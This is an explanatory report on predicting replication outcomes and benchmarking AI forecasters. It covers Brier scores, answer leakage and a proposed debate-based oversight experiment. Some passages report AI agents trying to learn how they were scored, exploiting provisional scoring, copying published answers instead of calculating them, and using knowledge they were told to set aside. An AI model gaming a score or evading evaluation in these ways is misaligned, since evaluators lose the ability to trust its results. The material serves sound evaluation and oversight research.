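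When SCORE's results came out, Andrew Tyner of the Center for Open Science told The New York Times (2026) that AI predictions of replication were "still not that impressive," though he thought they might have some merit. The center wanted models that consistently scored below 0.20, so that their forecasts would be useful in evaluating research. In round 3, seven of the 15 teams failed to score below 0.25.

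The organisers' accounts of the three rounds compare the teams' scores but not their methods, so they don't show whether language models did better than simpler programs. The organisers promised a more thorough analysis for autumn 2026.

### The parts of a Brier score

To separate calibration from the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures, statisticians group together all the claims that received the same forecast. Suppose group *k* contains *n*ₖ of the *N* claims, its forecast was *f*ₖ, and a share *o*ₖ of its claims replicated. If the share that replicated overall is *o*, then

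Brier score = calibration error − resolution term + uncertainty

where

- calibration error = (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*f*ₖ − *o*ₖ)²
- resolution term = (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*o*ₖ − *o*)²
- uncertainty = *o*(1 − *o*)

The calibration error is large when forecasts differ from what happened. The resolution term, which lowers the score, is large when some groups replicate much more often than others. The uncertainty depends only on the set of claims, so no forecaster can change it.

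Suppose a program gives 50 claims an 80% chance of replicating and another 50 a 40% chance. In the first group 70% replicate, and in the second 30%, so the overall rate is 50%. Each forecast is 0.1 too high, which gives a calibration error of 0.01 (0.1 squared). Each group's rate differs from the overall rate by 0.2, which gives a resolution term of 0.04 (0.2 squared). The overall rate gives an uncertainty term of 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5). The Brier score is 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.22. If the program lowered all its forecasts by 0.1, it would score 0.21, but it would be no better at distinguishing claims that replicate from claims that don't.

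The Center for Open Science points out that the uncertainty term barely changed across the three rounds of the challenge (0.249, 0.247 and 0.249). To beat a score of 0.25, a team therefore needed a resolution term at least about as large as its calibration error. Forecasting 50% for every claim gives a resolution term of zero, but the calibration error is tiny when about half the claims replicate. In round 1, the teams' forecasts varied a good deal but had almost no relation to the outcomes. Claims with high and low forecasts both replicated about half the time, so the variation only added calibration error.

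The replication rates of the top-rated and bottom-rated claims give a rough idea of the resolution term. In round 2, the top fifth replicated 23 points more often than average and the bottom fifth 22 points less often. The three fifths in between must have replicated at about the average rate. Treating these as three groups gives a resolution term of

0.2 × 0.23² + 0.2 × 0.22² ≈ 0.020

The same calculation gives a resolution term of about 0.010 for round 3 and 0.0002 for round 1. The term fell by half from round 2 to round 3, even though the gap between top and bottom fell only from 45 points to 32, because the formula squares the differences.

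These estimates are slightly low because they ignore any distinctions within the groups. Even so, they suggest that better calibration alone would not have brought the typical team in round 2 to the organisers' target. With a resolution term of 0.020 and perfect calibration, that team would have scored about 0.227. For a perfectly calibrated program that sorted claims into two halves to score 0.20, about 72% of the claims in one half and 28% in the other would have to replicate.

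### What went wrong in round 3

The organisers think weaker calibration may have contributed more to the decline than the drop in resolution. One possible reason is that teams had seen the outcomes of the first two rounds, in which slightly more than half the claims replicated, and expected the same again. In round 3 only 46% did. Someone who forecast 0.55 for every claim would have scored

0.46 × (0.55 − 1)² + 0.54 × (0.55 − 0)² = 0.2565

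Forecasting 0.46 for every claim would have scored 0.2484, which is 0.0081 lower than forecasting 0.55. That difference is the calibration error, (0.55 − 0.46)². A program that could tell good claims from bad would incur the same penalty if all its forecasts were 0.09 too high. The penalty is nearly as large as the estimated resolution term for round 3, so this mistake alone could have cancelled most of what a typical program gained from that ability.

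Programs were also overconfident about the claims they rated highest, which replicated much less often than forecast. If a program gives a tenth of the claims a 95% chance and only 60% of those replicate, this overconfidence worsens its score, raising it by 0.1 × 0.35², or about 0.012.

Chance may also explain part of the decline. With 41 claims, the replication rate has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so a fall from 55% to 46% is unremarkable. Suppose a well-calibrated program gives half the claims a 65% chance and the other half a 35% chance. In the long run it will score about 0.228, but it will fail to beat 0.25 about 15% of the time on 41 claims and about 3% of the time on 130. If all 15 teams had programs of this quality, two or three failures in round 3 would be normal. The actual number, seven, is well above that, but the teams forecast the same claims, so a few surprising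 outcomes could have hurt many of them at once.

The challenge's two baselines, constant and random forecasts, are both easy to beat for a program with any useful information. A formula based on the original p-value would be a harder test. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, estimate how large the true effects in a field tend to be, then use this to calculate how often a finding with a given p-value should replicate. In experimental economics, a finding with a p-value of 0.05 has about a one-in-four chance of replicating in a study of the same size. On earlier replication projects, their forecasts scored 0.216 and the prediction markets 0.220, though the outcomes had been public for years when Vu and Faridani ran this test. Without a similar baseline for the challenge's claims, it isn't clear how much the better teams gained from anything beyond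 the p-values they were given.

### Markets of people and bots

People might know things about a study that a program misses, while a program can compare the study with hundreds of others. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) combined the two by letting researchers and bots trade in the same markets. The bots had been trained on 402 replications. The markets, held in April 2023, covered 30 SCORE claims, five from each of six fields, whose outcomes were still unpublished. The human traders received the papers two days in advance and had $25 to invest in each market. Each market ran for 12 hours, and the bots could trade every second.

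The researchers also ran a market with only bots for every claim, and a third market with only people for claims in economics, sociology and psychology. The table gives the number of correct forecasts and the Brier scores, calculated from the final prices they published.

| Market | Right, all 30 claims | Brier score | Right, 15 claims in three fields | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bots only | 17 | 0.249 | 8 | 0.262 |
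| People and bots | 16 | 0.246 | 7 | 0.258 |
| People only | | | 9 | 0.244 |

Adding people to the bots made almost no difference overall. Seventeen of the 30 claims replicated, so someone who knew that rate and gave every claim a 57% chance would also have scored 0.246. In the three fields with all three kinds of market, people did slightly better without the bots. One price from the people-only markets is doubtful, because the paper gives it as 0.23 but lists the forecast as a success. If the true price was above 0.50, people were right on 10 of the 15.

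Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that mixed markets of people and bots consistently matched or outperformed markets of either alone. Reviewers on PREreview, a site where researchers comment on preprints, object that people alone clearly did better than mixed markets in psychology, as did bots alone in marketing and education. The reviewers, who used AI models to help them, also point out that the bots' prices for all 30 claims were between about 0.61 and 0.76, which amounts to predicting that every claim would replicate, so matching the bot market is not much of an achievement.

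The bots' prices may still have contained some information, because prices that all predict success can be higher for the claims that replicate. The bots' AUC was about 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the mixed markets. With only 30 claims, the standard error of each is about 0.1, so neither result is clearly better than guessing. The experiment was too small to show whether people and bots work well together, and five claims per field are far too few to show in which fields they do.

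### Why blind results were worse

The trading bots achieved the highest early accuracy, 89%, largely because they traded only on papers that resembled ones they had already seen. The challenge required a forecast for every claim, so its accuracy figures aren't comparable with the bots'. A program that answers only when it has good evidence can still be useful, for example to pick out some papers that need no further checking.

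Overfitting, in which a program learns chance patterns in its training data, is common in other fields and probably explains part of the gap as well. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* reviews papers that claimed complex programs were much better than decades-old statistical methods at predicting civil wars. In every such paper, information about the answers had leaked into the programs' training. After the reviewers corrected the errors, the complex programs did no better than the older methods.

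But withholding outcomes doesn't always lower accuracy. Altmejd and colleagues' program did as well on its registered forecasts as in cross-validation. Those forecasts covered 21 studies, so the 71% accuracy has a standard error of about 10 points, and a modest drop could have gone unnoticed. The new studies also resembled the training data. Both were largely social science experiments that teams had repeated using similar methods.

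The challenge's results fit the idea that programs need training data similar to the test. In round 1, teams trained on earlier replication projects, and did badly at forecasting whether claims from SCORE would replicate. In round 2 they had 132 outcomes from SCORE itself and did much better. In round 3 the organisers moved to health behaviour, and many teams did badly again. Other things changed between rounds, though. Seven of the 15 teams in round 2 were new, and the returning teams had had more time to improve their methods.

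The improvement in round 2 may have a less encouraging explanation. Some papers supplied several of SCORE's claims. If the organisers put claims from the same paper in different rounds, a program could have used the outcome of one to predict another. This would be a legitimate use of the training data, but it wouldn't help with a paper that nobody had tested before.

Noisy outcomes can't explain most of the gap. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) finds that one original study and one replication often contain too little information to decide whether a claim has replicated. But most of the outcomes that the early programs had to predict also came from single replications, and human forecasters predicted SCORE's outcomes better than chance.

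The next large contest will test a related skill, forecasting the results of randomised trials from their plans. The Agency Fund, a charity, is running it and offering $500,000 in prizes for the pilot. The first round opens in December 2026, according to the fund's *Prediction Tournament*. Unlike programs that forecast replications, programs in this contest won't have an original p-value to start from.

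## How can answers leak when the predictor is an AI system?

The organisers of the Predicting Replicability Challenge could withhold outcomes from the teams, but they couldn't inspect all the training data behind the teams' models. A language model learns from a large share of the public web, and nobody can list what it has stored. It may also search the web while it works. The table ranks answers from best to worst protected.

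| When the model makes its prediction, the answer | What protects it | What breaks the protection |
|---|---|---|
| does not exist yet | There is nothing to find | The outcome is already settled in practice |
| exists but is private | The people who hold it keep quiet and keep their files closed | A leak, an early release or a rival's publication |
| is public, but only since the model's training data ended | The model can't have memorised it | A wrong cutoff date, later training or web search |
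| has long been public | Instructions, date filters or a closed workspace | The model uses the answer anyway |

Organisers can be wrong about whether an answer exists yet. *ForecastGym* (2026) tested search results captured at the time of the forecast. An automated judge still flagged the results for 10% of the 60 questions as revealing the answer. Some were false alarms, such as one triggered by an article about an earlier game. In other cases the answer was already public, for example when a review score had passed the question's threshold.

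A private answer can reach a program without anyone cheating. In the crystal structure tests, one method picked up the copper complex's newly published shape from CCDC's database. An AI agent that routinely searches the web runs the same risk, and it may also find a structure that an archive has released early.

### Uncertain training cutoffs

Developers publish a model's knowledge cutoff to tell users when its information becomes out of date. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn researchers not to treat this date as a guarantee that the model has seen nothing newer. The date may cover only the first and largest stage of training, after which the developer trains the model further on newer material.

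Researchers asked a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. It replied that it knew of no meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The date may have been a guess, because newspapers were already discussing a visit in October. Information can also enter through the instructions that an operator adds to every conversation. Those for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

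The release date is a safer limit, since most developers leave a model's weights unchanged after release. But every new model has a later cutoff, so a fixed set of questions gradually becomes a test of memory instead of prediction.

Researchers often check for leakage by comparing a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, prove that this comparison can't separate memorised answers from legitimate knowledge. A model whose training data ends in December has better background knowledge for a question about January than for one about the following June, even if it has seen neither answer. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models, each only on questions that resolved after its cutoff, and split those questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five did significantly better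 on the earlier half, a difference that researchers using the usual check would have mistaken for leakage.

A sudden change at the cutoff is better evidence of leakage, because background knowledge should fade gradually. Zhang and Stadie found one, a jump of 0.078 in Brier score at GPT-5.5's cutoff in December 2025, but it rests on only 60 questions from before the cutoff. They also compared five suspicious-looking models with a model that could not have seen the answers, and found no significant leakage. That test could have missed leakage effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.10, which is large compared with the differences between leading forecasters.

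### How partial memory affects a score

A model doesn't need to remember an answer outright to benefit from it. Suppose its honest forecast would be *h*, the outcome is *x* (0 or 1), and stored information moves the forecast a fraction *w* of the way towards the outcome:

*p* = (1 − *w*)*h* + *wx*

If leaked information moves a forecast a fraction *w* of the way from its honest value *h* to the outcome *x*, the Brier score falls from (*h* − *x*)² to (1 − *w*)²(*h* − *x*)². For example, if an event happens and the honest forecast was 40%, the honest score is 0.36. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to the outcome raises it to 70% and lowers the score to 0.09, a reduction of three quarters.

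Zhang and Stadie tested this by training two copies of a model on the same news-style documents, except that only one copy's documents stated how the events turned out. One document about a question lowered that copy's Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 lowered it by 0.063. The benefit was greatest on the hardest questions, although it grew less there than the formula predicts. A benchmark with many surprising outcomes is therefore especially vulnerable to leaked answers.

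An AI system that has seen an answer can't always recall it. The coding agents in Dream-Folding-Bench did much worse on old CASP16 targets when they had no access to databases, so they had evidently not memorised the published structures well enough to reproduce them.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

If a model could set aside what it had learned after a given date, researchers could test it on thousands of old questions. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only knowledge from before January 2023, then asked them about 201 events that resolved before any of the models' training cutoffs and 276 that resolved after all of them. Human forecasters had found the two sets about equally hard. The models did better on the older set, and the instruction closed only 48% of the gap.

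One question was whether any new country would join NATO in 2023. Gemini 2.5 Flash put the probability at 100% and cited the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments' votes to ratify, which came after the cutoff date it was supposed to respect. Most leaks were harder to see. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems step by step, mentioned no later events in 98.8% of their explanations. Yet when all the models had to explain their forecasts, the remaining gap was larger for reasoning models (0.097) than for the others (0.067), so reading a model's explanation is a poor test for leakage.

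Memorised outcomes may not explain the whole gap. Models also had more background on 2023 than on 2025, and a fair test of a question from late 2023 would allow some of that background. But the models used it even though the instruction ruled it out.

Asking a model whether it knows something is no more reliable. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models play survey respondents who had never heard of certain real products, ingredients and organisations. In character, two models denied knowing the items in all 192 questions. In a separate experiment, five models playing the same kind of respondent rated favourable real items 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale than invented ones with similar names (psyllium husk was paired with "Psyllyer humb"). The invented names were imperfect matches, so some of the difference could come from how the words sound.

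Hiding the answer from an agent works better than asking the agent to disregard it, provided the agent can't find it elsewhere. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents recalculate the results of 48 social science papers from the original data and a description of the methods. In early versions, the agents could see the published results and often copied them. The researchers then blanked out the tables and barred the agents from looking up the papers. They also scanned the file paths and web addresses each agent opened, and checked for numbers that an agent had typed in instead of calculating.

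### Search results that reveal later events

Researchers who test a model on old questions often let it search the web but restrict it to pages from before the question opened. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked Google's date filter on 393 resolved questions. For 41% of them, the search returned at least one page that gave away the answer. On DuckDuckGo the figure was 55%.

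One question, opened in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a missile database from 2017 that its owners had updated through 2023, and a 2016 article with a sidebar about a launch in December 2023. A page can also leak an answer by omission, as when a timeline of conflict between the US and Iran runs to 2025 and mentions no war, which reveals that there was none by 2024.

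To measure the effect of leaks, El Lahib and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, different sets of pages for 93 questions. With clean pages it scored 0.242 (lower is better), barely better than always answering 50%. With pages that contained strong hints or the answer itself, it scored 0.108. The effect would be smaller on a typical question, because they had picked questions for which Google searches had turned up the answer. The same model also judged which pages leaked, but its judgments matched human labels only 76% of the time.

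Stricter filtering helps only partly. *ForecastGym* reran searches after its 60 questions had settled and filtered the results by date, but the remaining results still revealed the answer for 43% to 92% of questions, depending on the search service. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes three further defences: a language model that checks each result for signs of later events, date limits on other tools, and a block on the websites that settle the questions.

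Removing pages that leak answers can also make a forecaster look better. Paleka and colleagues point out that an earlier version of a removed page might have misled the forecaster, so the filter removes that difficulty along with the leak. A filter also doesn't correct the order of the search results. When they limited a search for "wuhan" to pages from before December 2018, Google's results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only during the pandemic.

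### Questions that hint at their own answers

Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100, and a test in 2025 includes the question because its answer is already known. She would not have turned 100 until 2026, so by 2025 the question could only have resolved as "no". A model can therefore deduce the answer from the test's date, without any information about her health.

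Answers leak when researchers keep only the questions that have already resolved. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier benchmark and 10% in another had this flaw. They recommend using a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the date of the test.

Questions written from old news articles have a related weakness, because newspapers report what happened far more often than what didn't. One such question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand. Even simple classifiers correctly answered more than 80% of one set of questions made this way.

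### Asking about the future or replaying the past

Two benchmarks try to prevent these leaks in opposite ways. ForecastBench asks only questions that nobody can answer yet. The questions come mainly from forecasting platforms and from databases that record things such as the number of protests in a country (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025, *ForecastBench*). The organisers draw up each set of questions ten days before forecasts are due but publish it only on the due date (Forecasting Research Institute, *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*). Teams then have just under 24 hours to respond.

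Bench to the Future 2 replays questions from October 2025, all of which resolved by the end of that year. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues explain that agents can't use the live web and instead search about 16 million stored documents, which the organisers saved before the outcomes were known.

| | ForecastBench | Bench to the Future 2 |
|---|---|---|
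| Questions | 500 a round (originally 1,000) | 1,417 |
| Updates | New questions every two weeks | Fixed set |
| What an agent can read | The live web | About 10,100 saved pages per question |
| Wait for a ranking | About 10 days for an early one, 50 for the main one | None |
| Margin of error, Brier score | About 0.017 for the top system's lead over the market price | 0.005 to 0.011 for differences between forecasters |

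The replay is more precise partly because every agent answers the same questions from the same documents. Liptay and colleagues say it can detect differences of 0.004. Most of their published comparisons are less precise, and the margin is about 0.01 for models from different companies. The benchmark still separated Claude Opus 4.6 (0.131) from Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.143).

Rerunning old questions under different conditions can also show why one agent beats another. When the researchers gave both models the same prepared summaries and no search tool, Gemini scored better than Opus, 0.141 against 0.153. Opus's lead therefore seems to have come from finding better information. A live benchmark can't rerun an old question this way because the web has changed since.

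But the replay soon becomes unusable for newer models. Claude Opus 4.7, with a cutoff of January 2026, already showed signs of leakage, so the researchers could not test it. The questions also come from a single period of about ten weeks, so one surprising event could affect many of them. The search tool may also let in some hindsight. El Lahib and colleagues report that the version built for the first Bench to the Future ranked saved pages by their position in a live Google search.

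ForecastBench stays usable over time, but it produces results slowly, and long-range questions contribute little until they resolve. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that the resolved questions lean towards short horizons. (Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it competes with the AI systems.) In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. But the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024.

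A more basic weakness is that the forecasters can see other people's forecasts. ForecastBench supplies a recent market price with questions from forecasting platforms. *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post (Dominus, 2026), analysed 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the due date, while none did significantly better after correction for the number of tests. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the supplied price and 68.1 with it, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Submitting the supplied price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Most of the models' score above 50 therefore came from the market price, although no answers leaked.

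Researchers can combine the two approaches by saving documents as they ask new questions. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) uses dated news captures and old versions of Wikipedia pages for its replay, and promises new question sets for a live leaderboard.

### The score can leak when the answer cannot

An AI system cannot steal an answer that does not exist yet, but it may be able to find out how its predictions will be scored, because the scoring procedure exists from the start. In July 2026, AI agents under evaluation tried to learn how they were being scored, according to an investigation that the independent evaluator METR published in August. Protecting the answers better would not have prevented this, so the scoring code and its settings need protection too.

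An AI system can also exploit a known scoring rule. In ForecastBench's original design, a platform question that had not yet resolved received a provisional score equal to the squared difference between the system's forecast and the latest crowd forecast. If the crowd forecast was 60%, a system that copied it scored a perfect 0, while a system that forecast 90% scored 0.09, even if it had good reasons. The error disappears when the question resolves, but that can take years.

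Rankings can also reward dishonest forecasts, even under a proper scoring rule. Suppose an election is a toss-up, and each of many questions has a 90% chance of resolving as "yes" if one party wins and a 10% chance if the other does. An honest forecaster says 50% on every question and scores 0.25, where lower is better. A gambler assumes the first party will win and says 90% every time. The gambler's expected score is 0.09 if that party wins and 0.73 if it loses. The average, 0.41, is much worse than the honest forecaster's score, but half the time the gambler beats every honest forecaster.

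Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a human forecasting contest who admitted to playing for first place in roughly this way. An AI system could do the same without intending to. If a developer tests many versions and keeps those that rank highest, they are likely to include one that gambled and got lucky. Repeating the test over several separate periods makes such luck less likely to last.

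### When a prediction shapes the answer

Predictions can also contaminate the answer. Experimenters used competitors' submitted models to solve four CASP14 structures and to improve a fifth that they had already solved. The predictions were still blind, because the competitors had not seen any of these structures when they submitted their models. But the ground truth might resemble a prediction more than it should.

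In X-ray crystallography, a detector records how strong each scattered beam is but not its phase, the position of the wave's peaks and troughs. An experimenter needs both to calculate a map of where the atoms are. A predicted model can supply approximate phases if it is close enough to the real structure. The first map combines the measured strengths with the model's phases, so it may show features of the model that the crystal doesn't have. The experimenter corrects the structure to better fit the measurements and calculates a new map, usually many times.

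With sharp measurements, this process removes most of the model's mistakes. But in regions that the data barely determine, such as a flexible loop, the experimenter may keep what the model proposed. Suppose this happens with ten residues of a 100-residue protein. The group that supplied the model gets full marks for them. A rival that put the loop more than 8 ångströms away loses ten points of GDT_TS, although no measurement showed which group was right. If most groups used AlphaFold and so proposed the same loop, the ranking would hardly change, but the field's predictions would look closer to experimental accuracy than they are.

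The raw data can settle the matter if they could have contradicted the prediction. Crystallographers normally leave a small share of their measurements out of the fitting and check whether the finished structure predicts them. They can also delete a doubtful region and recalculate the map to see whether the region reappears. The strongest check is a separate kind of measurement, such as the nuclear magnetic resonance that supported the prediction-based correction to Form B of the drug candidate.

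When the ground truth is a person's judgement, there may be no raw data to return to. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, for example, was consistent when she reread her notes, but that couldn't show what she would have concluded without the forecasters' comments. To find that out, someone else would have had to research the same claims without seeing the comments.

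## How could a test of AI oversight be built on answers nobody has yet?

Published claims awaiting replication would suit a test of AI oversight, because their outcomes are unknown but partly predictable. The experiment below is a proposal, but researchers have tried most of its parts separately.

### One experiment, step by step

Suppose research teams have agreed to replicate 400 claims from the social and behavioural sciences. The test could run as follows.

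1. Before any team collects data, the organisers post a replication plan for every claim and state which result will count as success.
2. The experimenters write the AI adviser's instructions, the scoring code and the rules for excluding participants, and deposit them in a public archive with a timestamp.
3. Four kinds of judge read each claim and its replication plan and give a probability that it will replicate. A fifth forecast gives every claim the same probability.
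4. The experimenters lock all the judgements in the archive and hide them from the replication teams, whose work they might influence.
5. The teams run the replications, and the experimenters score the judgements with the code they deposited.

| Forecast | Who or what makes it | What a comparison with the aided person measures |
|---|---|---|
| Aided person | A non-expert who can question an AI adviser | |
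| Unaided person | A non-expert with the same documents | Whether the adviser helps |
| AI alone | The adviser's model, with the same documents and no person | Whether the person adds anything |
| Expert | A researcher in the claim's field, without AI | How close the adviser brings non-experts to expert level |
| Base rate | The share of earlier claims that replicated, say 50% | Whether the aided person knows anything about individual claims |

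The base rate has to come from earlier projects, because nobody knows the rate for these 400 claims when the forecasts are due. A forecast based on the original p-value would take almost no work to add.

The expert here is another competitor, unlike in a sandwiching experiment, because the replication results determine who was right. Anthropic's researchers showed participants the correct answer after each question in their 2022 trial, but the experimenters here can't, because they don't have it yet.

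### Supervision or deference

Suppose people get 72% of the claims right with an AI adviser and 65% without one, so the adviser seems to help. If the adviser alone gets 78%, though, the aided people would have done better to copy its answers, and their supervision lowered accuracy by six points. If it gets 72%, they may have done nothing but copy. The people and the adviser do better together than either does alone only if the adviser alone scores below 72%.

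The claims on which the person and the AI system disagree are especially informative. If the AI system is right about 280 of 400 claims (70%), a person who always defers to it also gets 280 right. A person who overrules it on 40 claims and is right about 28 of them gains 28 and loses 12, for a total of 296, or 74%. Overruling the AI system raises accuracy only if the person is right in more than half of those cases.

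A pilot study by Ming (2026), *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, shows how much the AI-alone arm can change the conclusion. Participants forecast live questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, some with a language model and some without. Ming then sorted the people who had a model into three groups by how they used it. The average for all of them is calculated from her figures for each group.

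| Forecasters | Number | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 35 | 0.147 |
| People with a model, all | 42 | 0.136 |
| Mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the model to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| Models alone, average of four | | 0.055 |
| Market price | | 0.035 |

People with a model did far worse on average than the models alone. Without the models' own scores, the study would seem to show that AI assistance helps a little. Nine people did better than the average model, but Ming identified the three styles after the fact, and the groups are too small to show that reasoning back and forth caused the better forecasts.

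*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger trial without a full AI-alone arm. In November 2023, 991 people forecast six quantities for the end of the following month, such as the number of commercial flights in operation worldwide. One group could consult a version of GPT-4 instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Another had a version instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had a weaker model told not to give forecasts. Compared with the control group, the superforecaster group had 24% less error and the overconfident-assistant group had 28% less, but the difference between these two groups was not statistically significant. When the researchers left out one question that had a large effect on the result, the reductions were 41% and 29%.

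The reason a deliberately bad adviser helped is unclear. When the researchers asked the biased assistant directly about the flights, its forecast was 46% too high, yet the people using it had the smallest errors on that question. So they can't all have copied that number, though the assistant may have given them different ones in conversation. Running each assistant alone many times would show how good its typical advice was.

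When the model is much better than the people, supervision may add nothing. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a draft paper by Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), compared forecasts by models, 346 managers and three investors for 30 Kickstarter projects that were still raising money. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordered about 79% of project pairs correctly, compared with about 60% for the best human forecaster. No team of people and models did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone.

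### Advisers on randomly chosen sides

An adviser that gives its honest opinion tests only part of oversight, since supervisors must also cope with AI systems that argue for wrong answers. When researchers know the answers, they can instruct an adviser to defend a false one. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) note in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that this works only "as long as we know the ground truth". Researchers can't do it with a claim awaiting replication, because nobody knows yet which side is false.

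The experimenters can instead randomly assign two non-experts to hear opposite sides of each claim. One hears the adviser argue that the claim will replicate, and the other hears the adviser argue that it won't. Once the replication is finished, the experimenters know which argument was for the true side. With 400 claims, they have 400 arguments for the truth and 400 against it, whatever share of the claims replicates.

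If the organizers can assign only one person to argue each claim, they can toss a coin to choose the side. About half the arguments will turn out to support the correct answer, and because the toss is independent of the outcome, the claims in the two halves will be similar on average. Tests with known answers already commonly assign sides at random. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), a single consultant argued for a randomly chosen answer and so had a 50% chance of being right.

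These data are enough to calculate the *agent score difference*, which Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use to measure how far an oversight protocol favours telling the truth over lying. Let *p*ₜ be the probability that a judge gives the true answer after hearing an adviser defend it, and *p*𝒻 the probability that a judge gives the false answer after hearing an adviser defend that one. Then

agent score difference = ln *p*ₜ − ln *p*𝒻

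If judges believe a truthful adviser with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logarithms of those probabilities is about 0.29. A positive difference means training an adviser to be believed would push it towards the truth. The two probabilities needn't add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations.

The logarithm becomes infinite if a judge answers 0%, so in practice Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use a version based on the Brier score. It simplifies to 2(*p*ₜ − *p*𝒻), which runs from −2 to 2. Suppose one person hears the case for replication and gives the claim an 80% chance of replicating, while another hears the case against and gives it a 40% chance, or a 60% chance of failure.

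| | If the claim replicates | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the true side after hearing it defended | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Belief in the false side after hearing it defended | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Agent score difference, Brier version | 0.4 | −0.4 |

The 40-point gap between the two forecasts shows how persuasive the adviser was, and the experimenters can measure it before any replication is finished. The gap doesn't affect the agent score difference, which depends only on how far the average of the two forecasts (here 60%) is on the right or wrong side of 50%.

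A useless oversight protocol can look excellent if it is measured only by accuracy. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues give the example of an adviser that chooses its own answer and a judge who always believes it. Current models mostly tell the truth on such questions, so this judge would usually be right without supervising anything. The protocol's agent score difference is zero, because the judge would believe a false answer just as readily.

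In their own small trial, GPT-4o-mini judged 100 school mathematics problems. The Brier version of the agent score difference was 1.24 when the model judged alone and 1.37 to 1.42 when it judged debates. It fell to between 0.28 and 0.37 when the model questioned a single consultant, so the consultant made this judge much easier to mislead.

A debate needs only one judge per claim, because the judge hears both sides. The agent score difference is then the probability the judge gives to the right answer, on a different scale. Debate suits unresolved claims well, because the two advisers defend opposite outcomes and one of them has to be right. Only the advisers' sides and speaking order need to be randomized.

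*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on questions with known answers. Across five experiments, 507 people judged statements about little-known technologies. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while people who had a single consultant stayed at about 50%. The debate group started below chance, which gave it more room to improve. When AI models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but may have lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%.

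Carro and colleagues balanced the experiment so that about half the people started with a correct belief about the topic. Experimenters can't do this with unresolved claims, but they can ask people for a forecast before the debate and, once the outcomes are known, group them by whether they were right. Asking for a forecast could change the result, since the people in Ming's study who used a model to check their own guess did worst. Asking only half the participants would show whether it does.

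An adviser that is lying may give itself away. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people who questioned an AI consultant were right 87% of the time when it defended a false answer and 74% of the time when it defended the true one, perhaps because it lied badly. An adviser defending one side of an unresolved claim doesn't know whether that side is false, so the test measures whether judges favour the side with better evidence, not quite whether they can catch a lie. The AI-alone forecasts can partly fill this gap. If the model alone gives a claim an 80% chance, an adviser that argues the claim will fail is contradicting the model's own estimate, and the experimenters can check whether judges trust that adviser less.

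### How many claims the test needs

Suppose again that aided judges get 72% right and unaided judges 65%. If each group judges *n* different claims, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √((0.72 × 0.28 + 0.65 × 0.35)/*n*)

SCORE's human forecasts were scored against 37 high-powered replications. With 37 claims per arm, the margin of error would be 21 points, three times the 7-point difference. With 400 per arm it would be 6.4 points, so a 7-point difference would just count as significant. But if the true advantage were 7 points, an experiment of that size would detect it only about 57% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 690 claims per arm.

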